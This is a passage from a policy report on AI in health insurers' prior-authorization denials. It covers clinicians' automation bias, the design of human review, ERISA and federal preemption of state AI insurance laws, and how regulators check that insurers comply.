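Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the causes of breathing failure in written cases. The clinicians received some AI advice from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia too often in older patients. The ordinary model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, AI advice would help on average only if less than about a fifth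 of it came from the biased model.

Even physicians trained in AI can be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Those who received language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored lower than those who received correct advice on all six.

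Experience helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 20 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the most experienced.

| Experiment | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with correct or ordinary advice | Accuracy with wrong or biased advice |
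|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Not tested | 85% | 73%, with errors in half the cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Not tested | 80% to 82% | 20% to 46% |

These results only partly support the specialty requirements in Georgia and Iowa. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

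### From diagnosis to coverage review

An insurer's reviewer compares a file with written criteria, so some mistakes should be easier to catch than they are in a medical diagnosis. In the spinal fusion request, the software missed a faxed record of physical therapy, which a reviewer could find by opening the fax. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has no such simple check.

In other ways, automation bias is probably worse in coverage review than in the experiments. The advice in the experiments contained many errors, which may have made some doctors suspicious. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one. Reviewers also face time limits that most experiments lack, and they rarely learn what happened to a patient after a denial. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead qualified clinicians, but their percentages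 don't show how many coverage denials are wrong.

No published experiment appears to have tested insurers' own reviewers with and without AI advice. The closest evidence is the internal UnitedHealthcare test from 2021, in which clinicians denied more requests when they used the company's technology. Mello and colleagues also report concerns that, to cut costs, insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations.

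Research on government algorithms has had mixed results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a tool to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could look at other information about the family besides the score. A coverage reviewer who sees only the software's summary does not have other information to compare it with.

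Green (2022) is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal human check gives agencies an excuse to adopt faulty tools and lets them blame the person doing the checking. Green would require agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. For insurers, this would mean testing whether reviewers catch planted errors before relying on their review.

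### Features that make review effective

The table matches features of a review that are likely to matter with the closest wording in the state laws.

| Feature | Closest wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for each file | Arizona: the medical director reviews each denial individually | How long a review must take |
| Forming a view before seeing the recommendation | Arizona and Utah: "independent medical judgment" | Whether the reviewer may see the recommendation first |
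| Looking beyond the summary | Washington: the reviewer considers the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Whether a summary of the history is enough |
| Relevant expertise | Georgia: a clinical peer "participates"; Iowa: a similar specialty | In Georgia, how much the peer must do |
| Recorded reasons | Iowa: a signed statement of specific reasons | Whether software may draft the statement |
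| Tracking how often reviewers disagree | Washington: the yearly share of denials "aided" by AI | How often reviewers rejected the AI's advice |

Short time targets reward reviewers for agreeing quickly. If a spinal fusion file is 60 pages long, a reviewer with four minutes has four seconds per page. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes." Cigna's early 2022 dashboards also listed two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions. Medical directors received monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

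None of the 2026 laws appears to set a minimum review time or ban productivity targets. A fixed minimum would be crude, because a doctor can properly deny some requests in a minute and a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it. Limits on targets and bonuses would address the incentive to rush more directly. Arizona's requirement that denials be reviewed individually should at least stop reviewers from signing 50 at once.

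In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Recording an answer first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but it can lead them to ignore good advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, found no statistically significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first (85 percent) and those who gave their own opinion first (82 percent). Both groups did better than clinicians who used only conventional resources (75 percent). The trial's AI was generally accurate and pointed out where it disagreed with the clinician, so the result may not apply to a tool that simply recommends denial.

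*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In the experiment, 199 people judged meals with the help of a simulated AI, and some had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that showed clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the harm from its advice.

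An insurer could apply this to the spinal fusion request by first asking the reviewer to list the treatments the patient has tried and then revealing the recommendation, so the reviewer would have to look for the therapy record. The phrase "independent medical judgment" fits this practice best, and a regulator in Arizona or Utah could read it as requiring the practice. But both states forbid only sole reliance on someone else's recommendation, so an insurer could argue that its doctors may read the recommendation first. In Georgia, a peer can participate in a review without forming a view before seeing the recommendation.

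Washington's list is the most useful of these provisions for catching the missed fax, because a reviewer who reads only the summary probably violates it. But the software can still influence how the reviewer reads the patient's history.

Requiring reviewers to write reasons makes it harder for them to agree with an AI's recommendation without reading the record, but a language model can now write plausible reasons in seconds. Reasons that cite a specific page of the record are more informative than general prose because someone else can check the page.

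The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 1 percent of recommended denials, the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may not be checking its work. An insurer could find out which by giving reviewers test files with known errors. If they caught only two of 20 recommendations that overlooked a therapy record, the low override rate would reflect poor review.

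### When the software is the better judge

A current language model can process all 60 pages of the fusion file, while a reviewer with four minutes may not have time to read them all. The model's output may also reflect more knowledge of spinal surgery than an internist has. Requiring that internist to make the decision could then introduce mistakes.

Evidence from diagnosis makes this plausible. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources, yet physicians gained little from having access to it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap between models and physicians may have grown.

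No comparable evidence seems to exist for coverage decisions. Anterior's test measured its system only against nurses, so it could not have shown that the system was better than they were. In a fair test, independent specialists would judge the same files as the model and the insurer's reviewers, without knowing who had decided what. Even a model that is excellent at diagnosis could produce too many denials if the insurer set it up badly.

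Even a weak reviewer can reduce wrongful denials when the model is accurate. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 denials, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A hurried reviewer reverses 20 of the wrong denials but also 40 of the correct ones. Wrongful denials fall from 50 to 30, but total mistakes rise from 50 to 70 because the reviewer has added 40 wrongful approvals. If a wrongful denial does ten times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the review reduces total harm from 500 units to 340. If the two do equal harm, the review increases it from 50 units to 70.

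An insurer could also use a strong model to check the reviewer. Before a doctor signs the fusion denial, the model could search the file for evidence that supports approval and show the doctor the page with the therapy record. Georgia and Washington would both allow this, because a clinician would still make the decision or take part in it. The doctor might come to rely on that search too, but if it missed something, the patient would be no worse off than if the doctor had not looked.

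## Which plans state law reaches, and whether federal law can override it

Whether SB 444 protects a patient depends on who pays the claims. If an employer buys a policy, the insurer pays for care and Georgia can regulate how it reviews requests. If the employer pays the claims itself and hires the insurer only to run the plan, ERISA blocks most state insurance rules. SB 444 may therefore protect only one of two Atlanta neighbors who carry cards from the same insurer, even if the same software and reviewers judge their requests for spinal fusion.

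### Who is in which kind of plan

Employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). Of the workers in these plans, 71 percent have self-insured coverage, with 25 percent at firms with 10 to 199 workers and 85 percent at larger firms. If family members follow the same pattern, about 111 million people are in self-insured plans and about 45 million are in plans that employers buy from an insurer. This split is rough, partly because the survey includes state and local governments, whose plans ERISA doesn't govern.

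State laws apply to the roughly 45 million people whose employers buy insurance, but not to people in self-insured employer plans. News reports often treat all employer plans as beyond the reach of state law. For example, Chatlani (2025), in *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*, wrote that state laws "do not apply to the 156 million" people with employer coverage. The article puts state-regulated coverage at about 90 million people, which appears to exclude those whose employers buy insurance.

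Insured and self-insured plans are harder to tell apart at smaller firms. KFF found that 38 percent of covered workers at these firms have a "level-funded" plan, in which the employer pays some claims itself and buys insurance against large losses. KFF counts only 25 percent of covered workers at these firms as being in self-insured plans, so it must classify some level-funded plans as insured. ERISA generally treats level-funded plans as self-insured, so state AI laws probably protect well under three-quarters of covered workers at smaller firms.

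*Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 million people in private Medicare plans, or 55 percent of the 64 million who could join one.

| Coverage | People | Do state AI laws apply? | Main federal rule on denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured employer plans | About 45 million | Yes | ERISA's appeal rules |
| Self-insured private employer plans | Up to about 111 million | Generally no | ERISA's appeal rules |
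| State and local employee plans | Part of the employer totals | If the state chooses | None specific to AI |
| Medicaid managed care | Most people in Medicaid | If the law or the state's contract includes them | A person with suitable expertise must decide |
| Medicare Advantage | 35 million | Generally no | A health professional must review medical denials |
| Traditional Medicare | About 29 million | No | Medicare's own rules |

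State laws also cover the policies people buy for themselves, including those sold on the Marketplace.

ERISA exempts government plans, so a state can extend its AI law to its own employees, as Washington and Iowa did. Those employees can lose that protection when they retire and join Medicare. In 2024, according to Freed and colleagues, 13 states covered their Medicare-eligible retirees only through Medicare Advantage. Those plans come under the federal rule instead of state AI laws.

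An insurance card doesn't have to show which rules apply. A worker can find out from the employer's benefits office or from the summary plan description, which ERISA requires employers to provide.

### How ERISA separates insured from self-insured plans

Congress wanted employers with workers in many states to be able to run one benefit plan under one set of rules, so ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Because SB 444 limits who may deny coverage, it relates to those plans, and this clause alone would block it for every private employer.

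An exception, the saving clause, preserves state laws that regulate insurance. Georgia can therefore apply SB 444 to an insurer that sells a policy to an employer. But another provision, the deemer clause, bars states from treating an employer's plan as an insurance company. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that this clause exempts self-insured plans from state insurance laws.

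The closest precedent for the AI laws is *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002). Illinois required health maintenance organizations to send disputes over medical necessity to an independent doctor and to cover the care if that doctor found it necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 as insurance regulation. Requiring a clinician to review a denial interferes less with an insurer than requiring it to accept an outside doctor's decision, so the AI laws look fairly secure for insured employer plans.

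Their patients may still have weak remedies. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that people in employer plans could not use a Texas law to seek damages from companies that had refused to cover care. ERISA lets them sue for the benefit itself. A worker who proved that an insurer broke a state AI law might get the fusion covered but receive nothing for a year of avoidable pain, though the state could fine the insurer.

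In self-insured plans, ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, and KFF reports that no federal guidance explains what this means when a plan uses AI. Labor Department rules require a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional when a patient appeals a medical denial, and that person can't have advised on the original decision. The rules don't require such a consultation for the first denial.

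Employers must also act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire, but in practice these duties have given patients little protection. KFF notes that enrollees have so far failed in suits accusing employers of breaching them in health plans. The Labor Department can sue, as it did over UMR's bulk denials, but it settled that case about a decade after the earliest denials at issue.

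State laws might indirectly benefit patients in self-insured plans, because an insurer may find it cheaper to use the same review process for all its business. But it could instead keep two processes and use the more careful one only for patients in fully insured plans.

### Whether a law on software vendors would reach further

Oliva proposes that states avoid ERISA by regulating the companies that sell coverage software instead of the plans that use it. Monahan finds this plausible because states already license pharmacists, tax insurers and regulate software that plan administrators buy, and nobody seriously argues that ERISA forbids this. Courts have tested a similar strategy in disputes over pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for health plans.

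The best ruling for Oliva is *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020). Arkansas had required benefit managers to pay pharmacies at least what the pharmacies spent on a drug. The managers argued that this raised costs for self-insured plans and made them harder to run. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, holding that a state may raise a plan's costs as long as it doesn't force the plan to structure its benefits in a particular way. By that reasoning, a state could make a vendor pay for accuracy tests even if the vendor passed the cost on to employers.

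The federal appeals court for Oklahoma reached the opposite result in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Mulready* (2023). Oklahoma had told benefit managers which pharmacies to admit to their networks and barred them from using discounts to steer patients to favored ones. The state argued that it was regulating the managers, not the plans. The court rejected this because plans depend on managers to run their drug benefits, so the network rules also dictated the plans' benefits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Another appeals court had upheld North Dakota rules on lesser matters, such as what pharmacies may disclose to patients, in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Wehbi* (2021).

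Coverage software falls between these cases. A validation rule resembles the Arkansas law because it wouldn't tell a plan to cover a particular treatment, such as spinal fusion. But deciding whether a claim meets the plan's terms is much more central to running a plan than paying a pharmacy is. If states banned unvalidated tools, a self-insured employer in 20 states might have to review claims differently in each. Products made only for deciding health coverage are also a less convincing example of general commerce than pharmacies or office software.

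Some parts of Oliva's proposal look more vulnerable to federal override than others. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court stopped Vermont from collecting claims data on a self-insured plan, even though the state had asked the plan's administrator for it. A duty to report how software decides such a plan's claims could meet the same objection. The private right to sue is at risk under *Davila*. A simple requirement that vendors test their products for accuracy would probably have the best chance of surviving.

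Oliva's fallback argument is that her law would at least reach insured employer plans. That argument depends on the saving clause, which the Supreme Court limited to laws aimed specifically at insurance in *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003). A state that defends its act as ordinary product regulation might therefore struggle to defend it as insurance regulation too. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by adding a separate section that forbids insurers from using unvalidated tools.

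Medicare Advantage plans are even harder for state law to reach, because federal standards for them displace all state laws except those on licensing and solvency. In *Mulready*, the court held that Medicare law also blocked one of Oklahoma's network rules for Medicare drug plans, even though the rule applied to benefit managers. Oliva's view that a vendor law would reach Medicare Advantage is therefore doubtful.

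### The federal rules for Medicare and Medicaid

The strongest federal rule on AI in coverage decisions applies to Medicare Advantage. CMS adopted it in 2023, and it has applied to coverage since January 2024. Under the rule, an insurer may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A physician or other health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review any denial based on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

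CMS explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. The insurer must look at the patient's current condition.

The federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to consider a patient's individual circumstances, but SB 444 doesn't require private insurers' software to take them into account. Neither the federal rule nor the state laws set a minimum time for the professional's review.

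In late 2024, the Biden administration proposed further rules against bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' use of AI. The Trump administration did not adopt them, according to KFF. CMS does not appear to have issued any new Medicare Advantage rule on AI in 2026. In traditional Medicare, the administration is expanding the use of AI in prior authorization through the WISeR trial.

Medicaid's managed care rules require that "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a service. This seems to rule out a denial by software alone, though the regulation doesn't mention AI. States can add stricter terms to their contracts with Medicaid insurers, such as a requirement to disclose AI use. Washington State could do this now for the Medicaid patients its new law doesn't cover. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, has drafted recommendations on automated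 prior authorization.

### The case for one national standard

President Trump and his advisers want Congress to replace many state AI laws with a single light federal standard. In his 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He objects that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News, "We need one national policy — not a 50-state patchwork of laws."

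The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also argues in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* that without a national law, companies may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California and New York would then in effect set policy for people who can't vote there. AHIP makes a milder case on behalf of health insurers. Its spokesperson Chris Bond told KFF Health News that they need a "consistent, national approach."

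The differences between the insurance laws give this argument some force. An insurer might use the same model for spinal fusion requests in Alabama, Georgia and Texas. Georgia and Texas let the model approve a request alone, but Alabama's law, read literally, does not. Georgia also lets the model recommend a denial, which Texas might not allow. The insurer can maintain several versions of its process or apply the strictest rules everywhere. If it applies the strictest rules, a patient in Georgia could wait days for an approval that Georgia law would let the model give in seconds.

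The argument about foreign rivals is much weaker for these insurance laws, because developers can build the same language models whether or not an Alabama insurer needs a doctor to confirm a denial. A national AI standard also wouldn't give insurers uniform rules, since states would still set their own deadlines, appeal procedures and qualifications for reviewers.

### The states' reply

Supporters of state laws answer that the state rules can't disrupt a national standard because none exists. Bores, the New York assemblyman, said of regulation to KFF Health News, "The question is, should it be state or not at all?" He is close to right about private insurance, because federal law guarantees appeals but contains no general rule on how an insurer may use AI in a first denial.

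Some state officials also want federal rules for AI. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Supporting federal rules for developing powerful models is compatible with wanting states to decide how insurers use them.

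States also doubt that a federal standard would protect patients. KFF says that a single standard could be easier for the public to understand, but that the government's current deregulatory agenda could make oversight lax. One proposed federal rule, still pending in July according to Manatt Health, would stop requiring makers of certified health software to disclose information about their AI tools.

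Even unsuccessful federal threats can weaken patients' protections. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that states may withdraw safeguards or settle for ones that insurers can easily evade. In Virginia, the threat to broadband money helped persuade lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The number of insurance laws passed in 2026 suggests that the threat has had much less effect nationally.

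### From the failed moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025, a House committee approved a 10-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or "automated decision systems." A Senate version made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money.

The proposed moratorium was broad enough to threaten the insurance laws, though *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Democratic Senator Cantwell's list of laws at risk, does not mention them. California's ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial would have been an obvious target. Its rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care would have had a better chance of surviving, since it applies whether or not an insurer uses software. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

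President Trump then turned to his own powers. His order of 11 December 2025 contains several measures against state AI laws:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge them in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states on the list lose access to some broadband money.
- Federal agencies must consider withholding other grants from states that enact or enforce laws the administration opposes.
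- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- The president's advisers must draft a national law for Congress.

The Commerce Department was due to publish its list by 11 March 2026 but still had not done so in July, according to Manatt Health. By then the task force had acted in only one case. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, a general law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court suspended enforcement while the case was pending, and Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court decided whether it was constitutional.

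The challenge by xAI and the Justice Department to Colorado's 2024 AI act is the closest to a challenge to an insurance AI law. The act would have covered insurers' utilization reviews, according to the National Health Law Program, but its replacement broadly exempts organizations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. Coloradans will therefore depend mainly on the state's separate insurance law, HB 1139, which neither xAI nor the Justice Department had challenged.

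In November 2026, the Justice Department created another AI task force, separate from the group that challenges state laws. The new task force coordinates criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Under the Constitution, the federal law that overrides conflicting state law consists of the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorized. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president can use one to direct the attorney general to sue Georgia, but SB 444 remains in force unless a judge finds a legal reason to block it.

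Carmel Shachar, a health law scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the power to preempt generally comes from Congress, which had twice declined to bar states from regulating AI. She thought a challenge to the order "would be very likely to succeed." The order requires officials to act within existing law. The order's threat to states' funding may matter more than its legal theories, because a state can lose money, or fear losing it, without a court ruling on its AI law.

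The administration's most ambitious legal claim comes from the FTC, which in July 2026 sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In any case, a policy statement only explains how an agency reads a statute and does not bind courts.

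State laws on insurers' denials are harder to challenge than laws on chatbots or hiring software because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects state regulation of insurance. Under the act, a federal statute doesn't override a state law regulating the "business of insurance" unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. The FTC Act applies to insurance only where states don't regulate it. McCarran-Ferguson also largely removes the argument that state insurance rules burden interstate commerce, which is one of the grounds the executive order gives the task force. Insurers could reply that reviewing medical necessity isn't part of the "business of insurance," a phrase courts have sometimes read narrowly.

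No one appears to have sued to block any of the state laws on AI in utilization review. An insurer that sued would have to explain publicly why it objected to having clinicians review denials, when the industry says they already do.

Rules on discrimination and disclosure are probably more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the clauses on human review. In its case against Colorado, which concerned discrimination, the Justice Department argued that the state was effectively making developers take race and sex into account, in violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department could try a similar argument against Washington's insurance law, which also forbids discrimination by AI tools. The executive order singles out laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of free speech rights, and insurers might use that argument against duties to report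 on their AI. Georgia's SB 444 neither forbids discrimination by AI tools nor requires insurers to report on their AI.

### What the 2026 framework would preserve

The administration sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law on 20 March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers, along with their rules on zoning and on their own use of AI, including through procurement. The exception for states' own use of AI could protect Connecticut's rules for its state employee plans and AI terms in Medicaid contracts.

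How Congress writes the consumer exception would determine whether it preserves the insurance laws. The White House refers to "laws of general applicability," which suggests laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. But its examples include "particular laws" that protect consumers, and a state would argue that a rule on insurance denials is one of them. KFF reads the framework as accepting that some state protections should survive.

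Another recommendation, that states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be "lawful if performed without AI," weakens the states' position. An insurer could argue that denying an unnecessary spinal fusion is lawful, so a state shouldn't restrict the use of AI to do it. A state could answer that a denial without a qualified reviewer is unlawful whether a person or an AI system produces it. That answer works well for Arizona and Utah, whose laws forbid relying solely on a recommendation from any source. It works less well for Texas, whose ban applies only to automated systems.

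If federal law preempted SB 444, the effect in Georgia might be limited, because the state's 2021 law on clinical peers doesn't mention AI and would remain. Georgia would mainly lose SB 444's rule on when the peer must take part. A legislature worried about preemption could apply that rule to every denial, whether or not the insurer used AI.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules, and the leading proposals have become narrower. A draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the latest action.

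The FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with building biological weapons. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose these risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), states could still regulate the companies and people that use AI. These include a health insurer that buys a model to review spinal fusion requests, so the bill would not affect SB 444 and similar laws. Oliva's proposal would regulate developers, but for faulty coverage decisions rather than catastrophes, so the bill would probably not override it either.

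In November, Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, as Broadband Breakfast reported. A draft by Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn would preempt state AI laws more broadly and write the administration's agenda into law, though it would let people sue AI companies for some harms.

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democratic control makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely, but President Trump can veto a federal standard he considers too strict. The state insurance laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 will therefore almost certainly start without a federal statute overriding them.

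## How regulators can check that insurers comply

If a Georgia insurer's software denies a spinal fusion before a clinical peer has taken part in the decision, the denial letter can look the same as one sent after a proper review. To find the violation, the Insurance Commissioner would need the insurer's internal records of when it sent the letter and when the peer first opened the file.

SB 444 has no reporting requirement, so Georgia relies mostly on complaints and the Commissioner's general power to investigate. Other states have added more ways to check compliance.

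### Notices and certificates

Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to its Insurance Department and on their websites. From January 2027, the department will learn which companies use AI, but not which denials it influenced. Indiana's rule is more specific and requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to deny prior authorization. That disclosure gives a doctor reason to ask whether anyone read the patient's records. But an insurer could put the same sentence in every denial letter to be safe, and the doctor would then learn nothing from it about the individual case.

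Alabama relies on the certificates that insurers sign each year about their AI. Since September 2024, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) has required a broader certificate from insurers based in the state. An insurer that complies with the law using methods other than those the department recommends must describe its methods.

A certificate shows the regulator only what the insurer believes or is willing to sign. The insurer may not know enough about a tool it bought to certify it accurately. Still, proving that a certificate was false is probably easier for a regulator than proving how much a doctor relied on a recommendation.

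### Inspecting the software

Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a company's automated decision system at any time, and California also allows state inspections. An inspector can see the score at which a model approves a request, the instructions an insurer gives a language model, and the errors the insurer found in its own tests. The inspector could also run old requests through the tool to check, for example, whether it finds a faxed therapy record.

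Inspecting the software reveals little about how people use it. With the same model, one doctor could read every file while another clicks "agree" within seconds, so the inspector would also need time records for a sample of denials. An insurer could also change the model or its instructions after the inspection. Colorado's requirement that systems keep audit logs should help regulators detect such changes, provided the logs record them.

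KFF described the Texas and California rules in May 2026 but reported no inspection results, and neither state seems to have published any since. It is therefore unclear whether either has used its power to inspect these tools.

### The NAIC's bulletin and its examination tool

Regulators in states without an AI statute can still apply general insurance law. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin explains how they expect to do so, and by early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin applies to all kinds of state-regulated insurance and to uses of AI from pricing to claims.

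Connecticut's version, issued in February 2024, reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must meet the same legal standards as any others, including the ban on unfair claims practices. The department expects each insurer to have a written program for its use of AI, with senior managers accountable to the board. Controls should be stricter where a wrong decision could do more harm or where people are less involved in the final decision. The program should include tests for errors and bias, and checks for "model drift," a decline in accuracy as new cases start to differ from the model's training data. Where possible, vendor contracts should let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

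The most practical part of the bulletin is its list of what examiners may request. After a complaint about the spinal fusion, an examiner could ask for the insurer's inventory of AI systems, the contract for the tool that summarized the file, the sources of the tool's training data and its test results. The examiner could then find out whether the insurer had ever checked if the tool misses faxed pages. Regulators already had the power to examine insurers, but the bulletin makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know it should keep such documents.

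The bulletin does not require a clinician to make or review a denial. Under it, insurers should prevent an "adverse consumer outcome," but that term covers only decisions that violate existing insurance standards. In a state with no rule on who may deny care, a denial by software alone might not count as one. The Connecticut Insurance Department says its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices," so an insurer without a written program has not necessarily broken the law.

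Examiners also need to know how to judge the documents they receive. The NAIC's evaluation tool is meant to guide them, and 12 states were due to test it by September. Maryland is taking part in the trial, according to *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation by Kwei, the state's associate insurance commissioner for market regulation. A shared set of questions could help states with few AI specialists, and insurers could prepare one set of answers for several states. The NAIC does not appear to have published the trial's results.

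### What "aided by AI" can mean

Washington relies partly on the percentage of denials that insurers report as "aided by artificial intelligence," a phrase its law doesn't define. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests in a year. A clinician makes every decision, but a language model summarizes 800 of the files and recommends denial in 250 of those. Other AI software converts the paperwork for all 1,000 into data. The insurer could report 25, 80 or 100 percent, depending on how it interprets the phrase.

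| What the insurer counts as "aided" | Denials counted | Percentage reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the decision alone | 0 | 0% |
| AI recommended denial | 250 | 25% |
| AI wrote a summary of the file | 800 | 80% |
| AI handled any of the paperwork | 1,000 | 100% |

Two insurers with identical processes could therefore report 25 and 80 percent. The first row is hard to defend as a reading of "aided," but the other three are plausible. Mello and colleagues' concern about summaries is a good reason to include them.

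Even with a consistent definition, the percentage would be hard to interpret. If AI recommended 250 of an insurer's 1,000 denials one year and 400 of its 2,000 denials the next, the reported share would fall from 25 to 20 percent even though AI had recommended 150 more denials. The percentage also does not show whether AI summaries make denial more likely.

Regulators would learn more from separate counts for each use of AI. The Maryland Hospital Association (2026) wants to know whether insurers use AI to select claims for review, apply clinical criteria, recommend decisions or make them. Washington's first reports were due by 1 October 2026, but no figures from them appear to be public yet.

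### Maryland's quarterly reports

Maryland began collecting a similar figure earlier. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) announced the new question. Insurers first had to answer it in the report due on 30 January 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. They should have filed four of these reports by the end of October.

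Each company enters a single number on the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* for the denials in which it used "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in making the decision. The form does not define "used." Under a broad reading, the question covers nearly every denial, because insurers process almost all requests with some kind of software. But insurers have a reason to read it narrowly. Maryland law forbids AI and other software to "deny, delay, or modify" care, so a high number might look like an admission that they broke the law.

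Insurers must break down their denials by type of service and report how many they reversed on appeal, but they don't have to do either separately for denials that involved AI. So the state can't use the form to compare how often denials made with and without AI are reversed.

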